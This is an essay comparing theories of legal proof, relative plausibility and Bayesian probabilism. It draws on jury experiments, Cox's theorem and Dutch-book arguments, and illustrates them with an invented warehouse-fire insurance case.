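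The rule is different in criminal cases. To convict, the fact-finder needs a plausible account in which the defendant is guilty, and must also find every account in which the defendant is innocent implausible. If neither side has a plausible explanation, the fact-finder should acquit.

The parties supply most of the explanations, but fact-finders may construct their own. This matters because a party sometimes hides the account that would help most. Pardo and Allen mention a 16-year-old girl who was convicted of shooting a cab driver and never revealed her earlier relationship with him.

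The evidence scholar Richard Friedman objected that the number of possible accounts is infinite, since an accident might have happened at noon, at 12:01 or at any instant in between. Pardo and Allen reply that the law and the parties' disagreement determine how much detail matters. If the exact time doesn't affect liability, the fact-finder has no reason to treat each possible time as a separate explanation.

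### The warehouse fire without numbers

Applied to the invented warehouse case, the criteria give something like this:

| | The owner set the fire | The wiring caused it | A stranger set the fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerant traces | Explained | Requires flammable goods in the warehouse | Explained |
| Wiring complaint | A coincidence, or the owner's cover | Explained | A coincidence |
| Owner's phone near the site | Explained | Requires an innocent visit at that time | Requires an innocent visit at that time |
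| Main gap | No sign that the owner needed the money | No sign of which part failed | No sign of who did it or why |

All three accounts are consistent. The insurer's account, that the owner did it, explains the accelerant and the phone without further assumptions, and the insurance money is an obvious possible motive. It explains the complaint less well. The insurer could argue that the owner saw the bad wiring as a convenient excuse, but without other evidence that would be rather ad hoc.

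The wiring account needs two extra assumptions. It must assume that the visit was innocent, which is easy to accept, and that the warehouse held flammable goods, which the parties can check. If the inventory lists solvents, the second assumption is no longer ad hoc and the wiring may become the best explanation, but if the warehouse held only bricks, this account can't explain the accelerant. The stranger account has the most gaps, although it explains the accelerant as well as the insurer's account does.

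On the evidence so far, the insurer's account is probably the best of the three, though not by much. If so, the insurer would win under the civil rule. The earlier calculation gave the same account a probability of 0.47, and the insurer lost. The two methods might give the same result if the fact-finder combined the two innocent accounts, as Pardo and Allen's reply to Friedman may allow, since the policy pays out on either.

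A prosecution of the owner for arson would fail on this evidence. Someone had recently complained about the building's wiring, so a wiring fault is a plausible explanation even if it isn't the best one, and that is enough for an acquittal.

### Why its defenders prefer it

Pardo and Allen argue that their theory fits the way courts run trials. Each side presents a version of events. The party with the burden of proof has to offer one that contains every element of the claim, and the opponent offers one that lacks at least one element. American judges can take a case away from the jury when the evidence gives a reasonable person no basis for choosing between the versions. Nobody asks jurors for a prior probability or gives them a numerical threshold. In a survey reported by a federal court in *United States v. Fatico* (1978), judges attached different probabilities to the same standards of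 proof.

This argument is about what courts do, but the legal scholars Allen and Stein argue in *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof* that comparing explanations is also the better method. They judge explanations by similar criteria: coherence, consilience, causality and coverage of the evidence. They give three reasons for preferring this method to mathematical probability: it matches how people naturally reason, avoids the paradoxes that probability thresholds produce, and fits the substantive law, the rules about how people must behave and what they owe if they don't.

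The arguments from natural reasoning and from the limits of human jurors are much weaker when the fact-finder is a machine, but the point about substantive law applies to any fact-finder. Payment under an insurance policy depends on whether this owner set this fire, and an account of what the owner did that night addresses that question directly. Allen and Stein say that a fact-finder should look for the truth and not for "a statistical surrogate of the truth". A probabilist would answer that a probability measures how far the evidence establishes the truth and does not replace it.

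Allen and Stein also use the method to criticise two proposed reforms. Louis Kaplow wants the burden of proof to reflect the harms and benefits of the type of activity in question, and Edward Cheng wants fact-finders to decide with numbers instead of words. Allen and Stein consider both unworkable and think the existing doctrine needs no major reform.

### The story model

The main psychological support comes from Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie, who developed the *story model* of how jurors reach verdicts. In this model, jurors do three things:

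1. They turn the evidence into a story, a sequence of events that causes and human motives hold together. They fill gaps with inferences from their general knowledge.
2. They learn the possible verdicts from the judge's instructions, as lists of features such as the offender's identity, mental state and actions.
3. They match the story to the verdict it fits best. For example, a juror may have to decide whether a man "pinned against a wall" was "unable to escape", as a plea of self-defence might require.

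The most distinctive claim is that the story, not the original evidence, determines the verdict. *The O.J. Simpson Stories* (Hastie and Pennington, 1996) lists what makes jurors accept a story and feel confident in it. One factor is *coverage*, how much of the evidence the story accounts for. Another is *coherence*, which consists of consistency, plausibility (fit with what usually happens in the world) and completeness (having all the expected parts, including motives). Confidence also depends on *uniqueness*, because jurors will be less sure of either story if two are coherent.

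These factors are close to Pardo and Allen's criteria, and they reveal a problem that the criteria share with prior probabilities. If plausibility depends on what a fact-finder already believes, two fact-finders can apply the same criteria to the same evidence and disagree, just as they can with different priors. In the Simpson murder trial, for example, part of the defence case was that a racist detective had planted blood. Hastie and Pennington suggest that African American jurors found this more plausible than white people did because they knew of many more cases of police misconduct, though they admit that their analysis is speculative and came after the verdict.

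### The experiments

For *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making*, Pennington and Hastie (1986) recruited people from jury pools and had each one decide a case alone. They then interviewed these mock jurors about the evidence and the possible verdicts. The jurors summarized the evidence as stories, not as lists of arguments for and against. Jurors who chose different verdicts had built different stories, but they didn't differ systematically in how they understood the verdicts or how strictly they applied them.

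An interview might prompt people to tell a story, so the next study used a memory test. After reaching a verdict, mock jurors read sentences and said which had been in the evidence. They were more likely to "recognise" sentences that belonged to the story behind their own verdict, including sentences they had never heard. This suggests that people form stories without prompting. But as Pennington and Hastie acknowledged, jurors might decide first and then make up a story to justify it.

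Pennington and Hastie designed a third experiment to find out whether stories cause verdicts. *Explanation-Based Decision Making* (1987) reported the results, and a journal article followed in 1988. In the experiment, 130 college students listened to a recorded summary of a real murder trial, with 50 sentences of evidence for the prosecution and 50 for the defence, which claimed self-defence. The students then chose between murder and not guilty.

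All of them heard the same evidence, with the prosecution's half first. The experimenters changed only the order of the sentences within each half. In *story order*, the sentences followed the sequence in which the events happened. In *witness order*, they followed the sequence of testimony at the original trial, which made it harder to put a story together. The percentage who voted to convict was:

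| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

Putting the prosecution's evidence in story order raised the conviction rate by 15 or 28 percentage points, depending on how the defence presented its evidence. Doing the same for the defence's evidence lowered it by 19 or 32 points. The students also rated a side's case as stronger when its evidence came in story order. Their ratings depended on the order of the opponent's evidence too, as one would expect if a good rival story reduces confidence in the first.

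The experiment had 130 students in four groups, so each percentage probably comes from only about 30 people, and the exact effect sizes are uncertain. The students also heard a short summary and did not deliberate. Still, the experiment is fairly strong evidence that making a story easier to construct changes verdicts.

Hastie (1999), in *The Role of "Stories" in Civil Jury Judgments*, reports a later, unpublished study in which 75% of mock jurors convicted when an opening statement had prepared them for the prosecution's story, compared with 40% when it had prepared them for the defence's. Hastie also says that a weak defence story is worse than none, but the difference in conviction rates (48–54% with a weak story, 42–45% without one) was not statistically reliable, so the evidence supports only the conclusion that a weak story doesn't help.

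Civil cases are more relevant to arbitration. Hastie and his colleagues gave people from the Denver area four cases in which private citizens sought punitive damages from large companies. One concerned four boaters who drowned after a manufacturer failed to recall its boats properly. The jurors' written reasons and recorded discussions suggested that they usually started with a chronological story and then considered whether the company's conduct had caused the harm. Most did not address every question the judge's instructions raised.

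Models that don't involve stories have also described jurors successfully. Hastie notes that formulas in which jurors take a weighted average of the evidence had predicted their decisions better than Bayesian formulas had. He regards such formulas as useful summaries of the overall process, and the story model as a more detailed description of the thinking.

### From how jurors think to how they should

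The order experiment is a problem for anyone who recommends reasoning by story, because the conviction rate varied by 47 points across four groups that were given the same evidence. Under Bayes' theorem, the order of the evidence doesn't affect the result. Defenders of relative plausibility can reply that the order doesn't affect how well an account explains the evidence either, so these students were applying the criteria badly. That reply is reasonable, but it means the experiment supports the theory only as a description of how people reason.

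Hastie and Pennington describe a related weakness in *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*. They conclude that jurors are swayed by a consistent, plausible story and give too little weight to whether its sources are credible. They also watched four judges work through two of their trials. The judges also seemed to build stories, but they spent more time on credibility and on the strength of each inference. Four judges are too few to establish a difference, and Hastie and Pennington expected good stories to sway judges too.

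The law professor and psychologist Dan Simon agrees with Allen and Pardo that relative plausibility probably describes legal proof best, but thinks they have not shown it. Simon's *Thin empirics* (2019) responds to a later article in which they called their main disagreement with probabilists empirical. He objects that they define no unit of analysis, offer no testable hypotheses, and present no data. He also considers the story model too narrow a basis for a general theory of legal fact-finding.

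Simon's more serious objection concerns accuracy. Experiments on what he calls *coherence-based reasoning* indicate that people who judge evidence as a whole distort it to fit the conclusion they are forming. They may dismiss an item that should have raised a doubt, and a hesitant juror can end up firmly convinced of guilt. Because every item affects how the juror sees the others, information that isn't evidence can change how the juror sees the evidence. In the warehouse case, a fact-finder who suspects the owner may start to see the wiring complaint as part of the plot.

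In *The case for relative plausibility theory*, Hastie (2019) calls Allen and Pardo's theory the most valid description of ordinary fact-finders, "though sketchy", and a promising start for a normative theory. But he thinks the Bayesian approach is still the leading norm. Probabilists have applied it to many realistic and complicated bodies of evidence, while Allen and Pardo give little detail on how to draw the inferences and no comparable worked examples. Hastie's assessment carries some weight because Allen and Pardo rely partly on his experiments.

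Pardo and Allen's 2008 article offers a partial reply. Much of their evidence is legal, such as the structure of trials and the rules on burdens of proof, so their case doesn't depend entirely on the story model. They also argue that conclusions from explanation can be better justified than conclusions from a probability calculation, because the calculation itself depends on explanations. Someone has to think of the possible causes of the fire, and understand how each would produce the evidence, before assigning any numbers. They are right that a probabilist needs explanations as inputs, but this doesn't show that ranking explanations by their overall merits leads to more accurate findings. The mock-juror experiments don't show this either, because they measured verdicts and confidence, not accuracy.

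### Twelve meanings of "plausible"

Allen and Pardo do not define plausibility. The Swedish legal scholar Christian Dahlman thinks this is a serious fault. Dahlman (2024), in *What Does It Mean to Be «Plausible»?*, finds twelve meanings of the word in writing about legal evidence and defines each in terms of probability. Six of them apply to any body of evidence:

- *Possible*: the probability of the account is above zero.
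- *Degree of probability*: "very plausible" simply means "very probable".
- *Eligible*: the probability is clearly above zero but below one half.
- *Probable*: the probability is above one half but well below 1.
- *Front-runner*: no other account under consideration is as probable.
- *Predictive*: the evidence is almost certain to exist if the account is true.

The other six are variants of "eligible", "probable" and "front-runner". Three describe a first impression based on general knowledge, before evidence specific to the case is available, and three describe a judgment that more evidence could easily overturn.

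In the predictive sense, an explanation is plausible if it makes the evidence likely, but that doesn't make the explanation itself probable. If a woman has been killed, her husband's DNA is likely to be on her clothes whether or not he killed her. His guilt and his innocence are therefore both plausible explanations of the DNA, but they can't both be more probable than not.

Dahlman argues that courts using a word as ambiguous as "plausible" may treat like cases differently. In the earlier warehouse example, the wiring account has a probability of 0.32 and the account blaming the owner has 0.47. If the owner were prosecuted for arson, a juror who takes "plausible" to mean "eligible" would find the wiring account plausible and acquit. A juror who takes it to mean "front-runner" would find that account implausible and could convict, even though the owner is more likely innocent than guilty.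 Allen and Pardo surely don't intend that, but an AI system given the criminal rule without a definition of "plausible" would have to choose the meaning itself.

The ambiguity also causes confusion among scholars. The legal philosopher Hylke Jellema imagines a murder on a small island, where a man's medical condition at first makes him an unlikely suspect. The police then establish that nobody else had the opportunity. Jellema calls the man's guilt highly probable but still implausible, so Allen's rule would acquit him. Dahlman replies that Jellema uses "plausible" to mean plausible at first sight, which is not what Allen means, so the example doesn't count against Allen's theory.

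Dahlman also objects that nobody can properly test a theory whose central term is so flexible, because almost any verdict will fit one of the term's meanings.

Allen had already replied to earlier critics that plausibility could remain an "undefined primitive", since a theory of proof need not identify exactly what motivates a choice. Pardo and Allen also point out that the legal standards are themselves vague. Probabilists can't say whether "clear and convincing" means 58%, 65% or 72%, and picking a figure would change the standard rather than explain it. This is a fair answer to a complaint about vagueness, but Dahlman's complaint is about ambiguity, and a word with several distinct meanings causes more trouble than a word with one imprecise meaning.

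Dahlman also concludes that plausibility reduces to probability, which Allen and Pardo deny. His definitions show that anyone who calls an account plausible could restate that judgment as a probability, but not how the fact-finder arrived at it. Allen and Pardo can accept that the better explanation is usually the more probable one and still hold that people work out the probability from the quality of the explanation. They say almost exactly this in a footnote, granting that "in a sense" the more probable story wins but giving the probability no independent role.

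### Whether criminal proof is comparative

In *How plausible is the relative plausibility theory of proof?*, Ho (2019) mainly questions whether legal proof is comparative in the way the theory requires. Ho reads Allen and Pardo as comparing the prosecution's or claimant's account with one or more specific alternatives, not with the bare possibility that the account is false.

The civil rule clearly involves such a comparison. The criminal rule is harder to describe that way, because a juror has to judge whether the account of guilt is plausible and whether any account of innocence is, and can do both without ranking the accounts. If the account of guilt is excellent and the account of innocence is only plausible, a comparison favours guilt, but the rule requires an acquittal.

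The philosopher Larry Laudan had made a related point: this isn't inference to the best explanation, since jurors must reject the best explanation whenever a weaker one is good enough. Pardo and Allen agree, but reply that the criminal standard is meant to favour the defendant, so a weaker explanation should be enough to acquit than to convict. That explains why the law would want such a rule, but the rule now depends on how plausible an account must be in absolute terms, which a comparison can't determine.

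Pardo and Allen cite John Josephson's attempt to fill this gap. He proposed that reasonable doubt exists if there is a "real possibility" of innocence, meaning an account that breaks no known law of nature and includes neither completely unprecedented behaviour nor an extremely improbable chain of coincidences. The wiring account would pass, since it needs only some flammable stock and an ordinary visit by the owner. In closer cases, the juror would have to decide how improbable a chain of coincidences must be to count as extreme, which is a question about probability.

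## The view that comparing explanations is already a use of probability

Supporters of a third position hold that a fact-finder who compares explanations properly is already using probability, whether or not anyone writes down a number. Pardo and Allen come close to this position when they grant that "in a sense" the more probable story wins. If this position is right, the builder of an AI fact-finder doesn't have to choose between the two norms.

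### A friendly amendment

The law professor Jonah Gelbach accepts relative plausibility as a description of how courts find facts but, in *It's all relative* (2019), calls it a "friendly amendment" to probabilism rather than a replacement. Allen and Pardo had claimed that their theory is comparative and probabilism is not. Gelbach answers that probabilities can be compared too, and that comparison suits both leading versions of probabilism. Bayesians compare posteriors, while likelihoodists ignore priors and compare only how probable the evidence is under each account.

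These two comparisons can give different results. With the invented figures for the warehouse fire, the three pieces of evidence together have a probability of 0.08 if the owner set the fire, 0.036 if a stranger did and 0.018 if the wiring caused it. A likelihoodist therefore puts the owner ahead of the wiring by 4.4 to 1. Including the priors reduces that lead to 1.5 to 1 and moves the wiring from third place to second. Anyone who says that comparing explanations amounts to comparing probabilities must therefore specify which probabilities. Pardo and Allen count fit with existing beliefs as a merit in an explanation, which suggests that something like a prior belongs in the comparison.

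Wittlin (2019), in *Common problems of plausibility and probabilism*, describes relative plausibility as probabilism under the constraints of a typical trial. In her view, Allen and Pardo criticize only a narrow version of probabilism, one that requires numbers, assesses evidence one item at a time and involves no comparison. Probabilists of the last 40 years or so have mostly defended a looser version, which can assess the evidence as a whole and needn't use numbers. She adds that neither theory has an objective way to measure the strength of evidence, but she doesn't think this seriously threatens the accuracy of either. She would keep both, using relative plausibility to model how advocates present cases and jurors take them in, and probability to model whether evidence is relevant or prejudicial.

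Neil, Fenton and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling Competing Legal Arguments using Bayesian Model Comparison and Averaging*, turn the idea into a method. Each side gets its own Bayesian network, and the two networks may differ on what causes what. A network's plausibility is the probability it gives to the established facts, assuming its side is right about guilt and taking into account how credible the fact-finder considers the sources. The fact-finder then weights the networks and averages their answers. In ordinary Bayesian model averaging, if two models start with equal weights and give the facts probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02, their weights become 0.75 and 0.25. If the first model gives guilt a probability of 0.8 and the second gives it 0.2, the weighted average is 0.65.

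### Lazic's levels of analysis

Stanley Lazic, of the Canadian company Prioris.ai, goes further than Gelbach or Wittlin. In *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism* (2026), he argues that the two theories can't compete because they answer different questions. He borrows from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels for describing an information-processing system. The *computational* level covers what problem the system solves and how its outputs relate to its inputs. The *algorithmic* level covers how the system solves the problem, including the representations and steps it uses. Lazic sets aside the third level, the physical machinery.

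His example is a system that receives the numbers 5, 6, 1, 8 and 3 and returns 1, 3, 5, 6 and 8. At the computational level, it sorts numbers. At the algorithmic level, it might use bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbouring numbers that are in the wrong order. The slowness of bubble sort is a fault in that procedure, not evidence for or against the claim that the system sorts.

Lazic places relative plausibility at the computational level, where it describes the task of comparing explanations and deciding whether one is enough better to meet the standard of proof. Probability provides a procedure for doing that task. Allen and Pardo object that jurors don't calculate and that priors are made up. These are objections to a procedure, and Lazic thinks Allen and Pardo are wrong to treat them as support for their account of the task. Relative plausibility avoids the problem of finding numbers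 only because it doesn't specify a procedure.

This is a fair reply to the objection that jurors don't calculate, but the sorting example also shows where the argument is weakest. Two procedures for sorting the same list must return the same result. If choosing the best explanation and calculating posteriors sometimes favour different accounts, they are different tasks, and distinguishing levels won't reconcile them. Cognitive scientists also usually put Bayesian models at Marr's computational level, because Bayes' theorem fixes what the answer should be but not how to work it out. On that reading, the two theories do compete as descriptions of the task. Lazic therefore needs a separate argument that a rational ranking of explanations must agree with a ranking by probability.

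### From plausibility to posterior odds

He takes that argument from the American physicist Richard Cox, who published it in 1946. Lazic first represents the plausibility of an account by a real number, with a higher number for a more plausible account. He then requires that:

- plausibilities respect logic, so that a claim and its denial can't both be true;
- they respond to evidence as common sense expects, which rules out counting the same evidence twice;
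- the result doesn't depend on the route, such as considering motive before opportunity;
- the fact-finder uses all the relevant evidence that the law allows;
- equivalent states of knowledge get equivalent plausibilities.

Cox's theorem makes such requirements precise. Halpern, in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, sets out its two central assumptions. Write [A | X] for the plausibility of A given X. The plausibility of "not A" must depend only on the plausibility of A, through some function S:

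[not A | X] = S([A | X])

And the plausibility of "A and B" must depend only on the plausibility of A and on that of B once A is given, through some function F:

[A and B | X] = F([B | A and X], [A | X])

For probabilities, S(x) is 1 − x and F(x, y) is x times y. Cox argued in the other direction, from the existence of S and F to the rules of probability. A fact-finder who combines three claims must get the same answer whether they start with the first two or the last two, so F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z). If F is also smooth enough, it must be multiplication on a suitably adjusted scale. A similar argument about denials determines S. Every system of plausibilities that meets all the conditions can then be converted into probabilities without changing the order of any two claims.

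Lazic concludes that the relative plausibility of the prosecution's and the defence's accounts is their posterior odds. For the owner against the wiring, those odds are 1.5. Lazic compares the prosecution's account only with the explanation the defence actually gives, not with everything else that might have happened. In the warehouse case, leaving out the stranger can change which side wins.

The conclusion is also a little stronger than the theorem supports, because plausibilities equal posterior odds only after someone has converted them to the right scale. Suppose a fact-finder measures plausibility by the square of the probability. Those numbers satisfy both of Cox's central assumptions and rank every pair of claims correctly, but the owner's lead over the wiring becomes 2.2 instead of 1.5. Both measures rank the same account first, which is enough for an ordinary civil case between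 two accounts, but they differ on how much better it is, and a higher standard of proof depends on that.

### Simplicity and missing evidence

Allen and Pardo say that probability leaves out much of what makes an explanation good. Lazic tries to account for each missing merit in terms of probability. Background knowledge is the easiest to account for, since every probability already depends on it. The fact-finder can capture how well items of evidence fit together by assessing them jointly. If two witnesses independently tell the same strange story, it is much less likely that both invented it than that one did.

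For simplicity, Lazic uses a penalty. In his example, the prosecution says that the accused committed a murder alone, and the defence says that six unconnected people did it together. The evidence fits both accounts equally well, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Lazic multiplies the probability of the evidence under the defence's account by 1/F, which raises the ratio in the prosecution's favour to F. He suggests that F might be at least 15, because six people form 15 pairs.

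It isn't clear why the number of pairs should translate into odds of 15 to 1, and Lazic presents his formulas only as suggestions. A bigger difficulty is double counting. A conspiracy of six strangers is improbable before anyone hears the evidence, so its prior should already be low. Similarly, in the warehouse case, the figure of 0.1 for accelerant traces already reflects the wiring account's assumption of flammable goods. Penalising the same assumption again with an F of 2 would double the owner's lead, to about 3 to 1, with no new evidence.

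To account for gaps in the evidence, such as a murder case with no body, Lazic raises the likelihood ratio to a power c between 0 and 1. If c is 0.5, a ratio of 8 becomes about 2.8. He admits that choosing c may be hard. Probabilists can handle the gap more directly by treating the missing body as evidence and asking how probable its absence would be under each account.

### What Cox's theorem assumes

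If plausibility must obey Cox's conditions, explanationists have little room to disagree, but they can reject the conditions. Halpern calls it "a strong assumption" that beliefs are real numbers, because any two real numbers can be ranked. It may not always be possible to rank explanations. One account of the fire may be simpler while another covers more of the evidence, with no formula for weighing simplicity against coverage. The two accounts may then be incomparable rather than tied. A slightly better fit with the phone records would break an exact tie, but it might not put either account ahead if they are incomparable.

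The two central assumptions alone are also too weak to give Cox's result. Halpern cites an example by Didier Dubois and Henri Prade in which F picks the lower of its two inputs, so a story is as plausible as its weakest step. A story with steps at 0.6 and 0.9 then has a plausibility of 0.6, where multiplication would give 0.54. This rule satisfies both assumptions, but no change of scale turns it into probability. To exclude it, a proof needs a further assumption, such as that F always rises when either input rises. A lawyer who thinks a case is as strong as its weakest step has reason to dispute that assumption.

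Halpern found that even smooth, rising functions don't suffice when the number of possibilities is finite, as it is with three causes and a few items of evidence. The known proofs need further conditions. One version assumes that endless irrelevant events, such as coin tosses, can be added to the problem. Another assumes that the same F and S apply to every possible problem. None of the versions Halpern knew of allows a fact-finder to use only a fixed set of grades, such as "weak", "plausible" and "compelling". He considers all the sets of assumptions rather strong and arguably not natural.

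Colyvan (2004), in *The philosophical significance of Cox's theorem*, uses logic to argue for a similar conclusion, that the theorem does not make probability the only consistent way to represent uncertainty. Part of the dispute is whether every claim must be either true or false. This matters for vague questions, such as whether a driver took reasonable care, but hardly at all for who started a fire.

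The best answer to Halpern is a different proof, given in Van Horn's *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017). It requires only that plausibilities preserve four features of ordinary logic, without assuming that they are numbers or that any two can be ranked. Plausibilities must stay the same when a statement is replaced with an equivalent one, when a new term is defined, and when irrelevant information is added. And if A implies B but B doesn't imply A, then A must be less plausible than B. Van Horn proves from these requirements that plausibilities must be probabilities, and that the probability of A given X is the share of the possible cases allowed by X in which A is true.

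This removes the objection about incomparable beliefs, but it restricts where priors can come from. If the fact-finder knows only that exactly one of the owner, the wiring and a stranger caused the fire, each has a probability of one third. Any other prior has to come from information stated as definite propositions. Van Horn leaves open whether looser knowledge, such as a tendency of arsonists to leave their phones at home, can always be stated that way. Much of what a judge knows about how people behave is loose in this way.

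Lazic ends by challenging sceptics to write a program that reasons by relative plausibility. A language model told to compare two accounts and pick the better one arguably meets the challenge, since it returns a verdict without being given a prior or a likelihood. Lazic could reply that nobody has specified the model's procedure either. Experiments can test whether the model's judgments nevertheless behave like probabilities.

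### Allen and Pardo's reply

Allen and Pardo had answered a probabilist challenge three years before Lazic's paper. Aitken, Taroni and Bozza (2022), in *Evidence, probability and relative plausibility*, had argued that probability can meet the objections raised by supporters of relative plausibility. They said its rules are the only way to combine uncertainties about different items of evidence. They also said it can deal with evidence that both sides say supports them, as the owner and the insurer might both say of the wiring complaint.

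Allen and Pardo's reply, *Evidence, probability, and relative plausibility* (2023), is mainly about scope. Aitken and his co-authors discuss how a fact-finder should decide whether a claim is true. Relative plausibility is meant to explain the whole process of proof, including how parties present evidence, how judges supervise juries, and how litigation runs before and after trial. Allen and Pardo say that even if their critics were right about everything, relative plausibility could still be the best explanation of that process. They don't concede that the critics are right, and they specifically reject the foundations of the argument, but they say their theory "preserves a place for probabilistic reasoning".

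The point about scope is sound, and Aitken and colleagues disclaim any model of the legal process as a whole. But it is little help to someone designing an AI arbitrator, who needs to know how the system should get from the exhibits to a finding. That is the one part of the process that both theories cover, and there the 2023 reply defends relative plausibility as a description of courts without showing that comparing explanations differs from comparing probabilities.

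Allen and Pardo also report that sixteen of the twenty commentators on one of their earlier articles more or less agreed that the field is shifting towards explanations. This doesn't count against the third position, because someone can accept the shift and still think, as Gelbach does, that explanations and probabilities work together. The probabilists haven't moderated their claims. By 2026 Bozza and colleagues were calling the Bayesian model "a logical necessity" for preventing miscarriages of justice, which is more than Cox's theorem can establish while its assumptions are in dispute.

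### Whether a good explanation deserves extra credit

Relative plausibility would clearly differ from probability if an explanation's quality counted for something beyond its prior and likelihood. In *Inference to the Best Explanation*, the philosopher Peter Lipton distinguished the *likeliest* explanation, the one most probably true, from the *loveliest*, the one that would provide the most understanding if it were true. For example, "Opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power" is very likely but explains almost nothing, while a good conspiracy theory would explain a great deal but is probably false.

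A more informative explanation can be less probable, as the warehouse case shows. "The owner set the fire" is less informative than "the owner was losing money, learned of the wiring complaint, saw that it would hide an arson and set the fire". The longer account explains the complaint and supplies a motive, but it can't be more probable than the shorter one, because it is true only if the shorter one is. A fact-finder drawn to the longer account because it explains so much could become too confident in its details.

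Lipton himself thought that loveliness is a guide to likeliness. People often can't judge directly how probable an account is, so they consider how well it would explain the evidence and use that to estimate something like a prior or a likelihood. This fits Pardo and Allen's claim that judging explanations comes first, and it is compatible with Bayes' theorem as long as the calculation counts explanatory merit only once.

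In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), Bas van Fraassen argued against the alternative, in which the best explanation gets more probability than Bayes' theorem gives it. He used a Dutch book that exploits how probabilities change, so it works even against someone whose probabilities obey the axioms at every moment.

Suppose the fire was caused by either the owner or the wiring, and the fact-finder gives each a probability of 0.5. A laboratory is about to report on accelerant. Traces have a probability of 0.8 if the owner did it and 0.2 if the wiring did, so the chance of a positive report is 0.5. After a positive report, Bayes' theorem would put the owner at 0.8. The fact-finder plans to go to 0.9, because arson would then be the best explanation. A bookmaker who knows of the plan offers these bets:

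1. The fact-finder sells, for 80p, a ticket that pays £1 if the owner did it. The sale is void if the report is negative.
2. The fact-finder bets 5p at even odds that the report will be positive.
3. If the report is positive, the fact-finder buys the ticket back for 90p.

Each bet is fair by the fact-finder's own probabilities at the time, but together they guarantee a loss of 5p. If the report is positive, the fact-finder loses 10p on the ticket and wins 5p on the side bet. If it is negative, the ticket is void and the fact-finder loses 5p on the side bet.

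The argument shows that the plan conflicts with the probabilities the fact-finder already holds. Van Fraassen didn't conclude that everyone must follow Bayes' theorem, since people can change their minds without following any rule announced beforehand. Software with a bonus written into it does follow such a rule, so the argument applies to it. Lazic's simplicity penalty is harmless if it is fixed in advance and applied once, because it is then equivalent to a lower prior. But his power c is vulnerable to the argument. With c at 0.5, the likelihood ratio of 4 in this example becomes 2 and the owner ends up at 0.67 instead of 0.8, so a bookmaker could run the same bets in reverse. The fact-finder could avoid this only by saying that 0.8 and 0.2 were never the real probabilities of the evidence.

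Igor Douven, a philosopher who defends inference to the best explanation, replies that a sure loss depends on how someone chooses bets as well as on how they update. Someone who foresaw the whole series of bets could refuse the first one. He also argues that giving a bonus to the best explanation may have advantages. In a 2013 article in *The Philosophical Quarterly*, he simulated tosses of a coin with eleven hypotheses about its chance of heads, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. One simulated reasoner used only Bayes' theorem, while the other also gave a bonus after each toss to the hypothesis that best explained the results so far. On average, the reasoner with the bonus became highly confident of the true hypothesis sooner.

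A calculation with the same eleven hypotheses, equal priors and a bonus of 0.1 shows how large the effect can be. (The bonus goes to the best hypothesis before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.) If the coin always lands heads, the probability of the true hypothesis develops like this:

| Heads in a row | Bayes' theorem | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
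| 8 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 22 | 0.90 | above 0.99 |

With the bonus, the reasoner passes 0.9 after 8 tosses instead of 22. But a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has a 43% chance of starting with eight heads, and the reasoner would then be just as sure, wrongly, that it always lands heads. If all eleven kinds of coin are equally common, only about 60% of coins that start with eight heads always land heads. The reasoner's 0.9 is too high, and a court that convicted at 0.9 would in effect be convicting at 0.6. A Bayesian who accepted 0.6 would have stopped after nine heads.

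A bonus could still improve accuracy where the priors are bad, for example if coins that always land heads are much more common than one in eleven. Better priors would also solve that problem, and the parties to a dispute could see and challenge them.

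## Cases in which the two norms give different verdicts

Two fact-finders can agree on every probability in the warehouse case and still decide it differently. The insurer's account has a probability of 0.47 and the wiring account 0.32, so the insurer wins if the fact-finder chooses the more probable of the two. But if the insurer's account needs a probability above one half, the insurer has to pay.

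### A third account

The verdict turns on how the fact-finder treats the stranger:

| What the insurer's account has to beat | Insurer's account | Rival | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wiring, with the stranger left out | 0.60 | 0.40 | Insurer |
| The wiring and the stranger, one at a time | 0.47 | 0.32 and 0.21 | Insurer |
| "The wiring or a stranger" as one account | 0.47 | 0.53 | Owner |

Either norm can produce either verdict, depending on how the fact-finder treats the stranger. A probabilist who leaves the stranger out, dividing the other two probabilities by their total so that they add up to 1 again, finds for the insurer. Someone who compares explanations but lets the owner plead "the wiring or a stranger" finds for the owner.

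Allen and Pardo argue for comparing only the accounts that the parties put forward. In their example, the claimant's account has a probability of 0.4 and the defendant's has 0.2. They would find for the claimant, whose account is twice as likely to be true. They add that the parties choose what to dispute, and that no trial can examine everything that might have happened that day.

Whether the claimant should win at 0.4 depends on the other 0.4 of probability, which neither party's explanation covers. If the defendant owes nothing in any of those uncovered possibilities, a finding for the claimant has a 60% chance of being wrong. This is Di Bello's argument for keeping a fixed threshold. But if the defendant is liable in more than a quarter of them, the total probability of liability is above one half.

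Di Bello also answers the point about parties controlling their case. People say that one of the tickets in a lottery is certain to win, although a disaster could stop the draw, because they leave disasters out of the calculation. A court can likewise apply the threshold only to the possibilities the parties have left open, and ignore lightning if nobody mentions it. This works, but the threshold then gives no verdict until someone has settled which possibilities are open.

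In *What is Relative Plausibility?*, Schwartz and Sober doubt that the two rules often give different verdicts. If the parties agree that theirs are the only two accounts, or jurors ignore any others, the more probable account always has a probability above one half. The rules differ only when jurors knowingly assign a substantial probability to accounts that neither side has offered. Schwartz and Sober say that Allen and Pardo have no evidence that jurors do this.

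Bas van Fraassen's *Laws and Symmetry* gives a general reason to expect the two norms to give different verdicts. The best available explanation may be only the best of a bad lot. Beating its rivals makes an explanation probably true only if the true explanation is probably among those considered, and comparing them with one another can't establish that. Someone has to judge separately how likely it is that everyone has missed the true explanation. Many defenders of inference to the best explanation, including Lipton, reply that the best explanation must also be good enough, but Pardo and Allen's civil rule doesn't require this.

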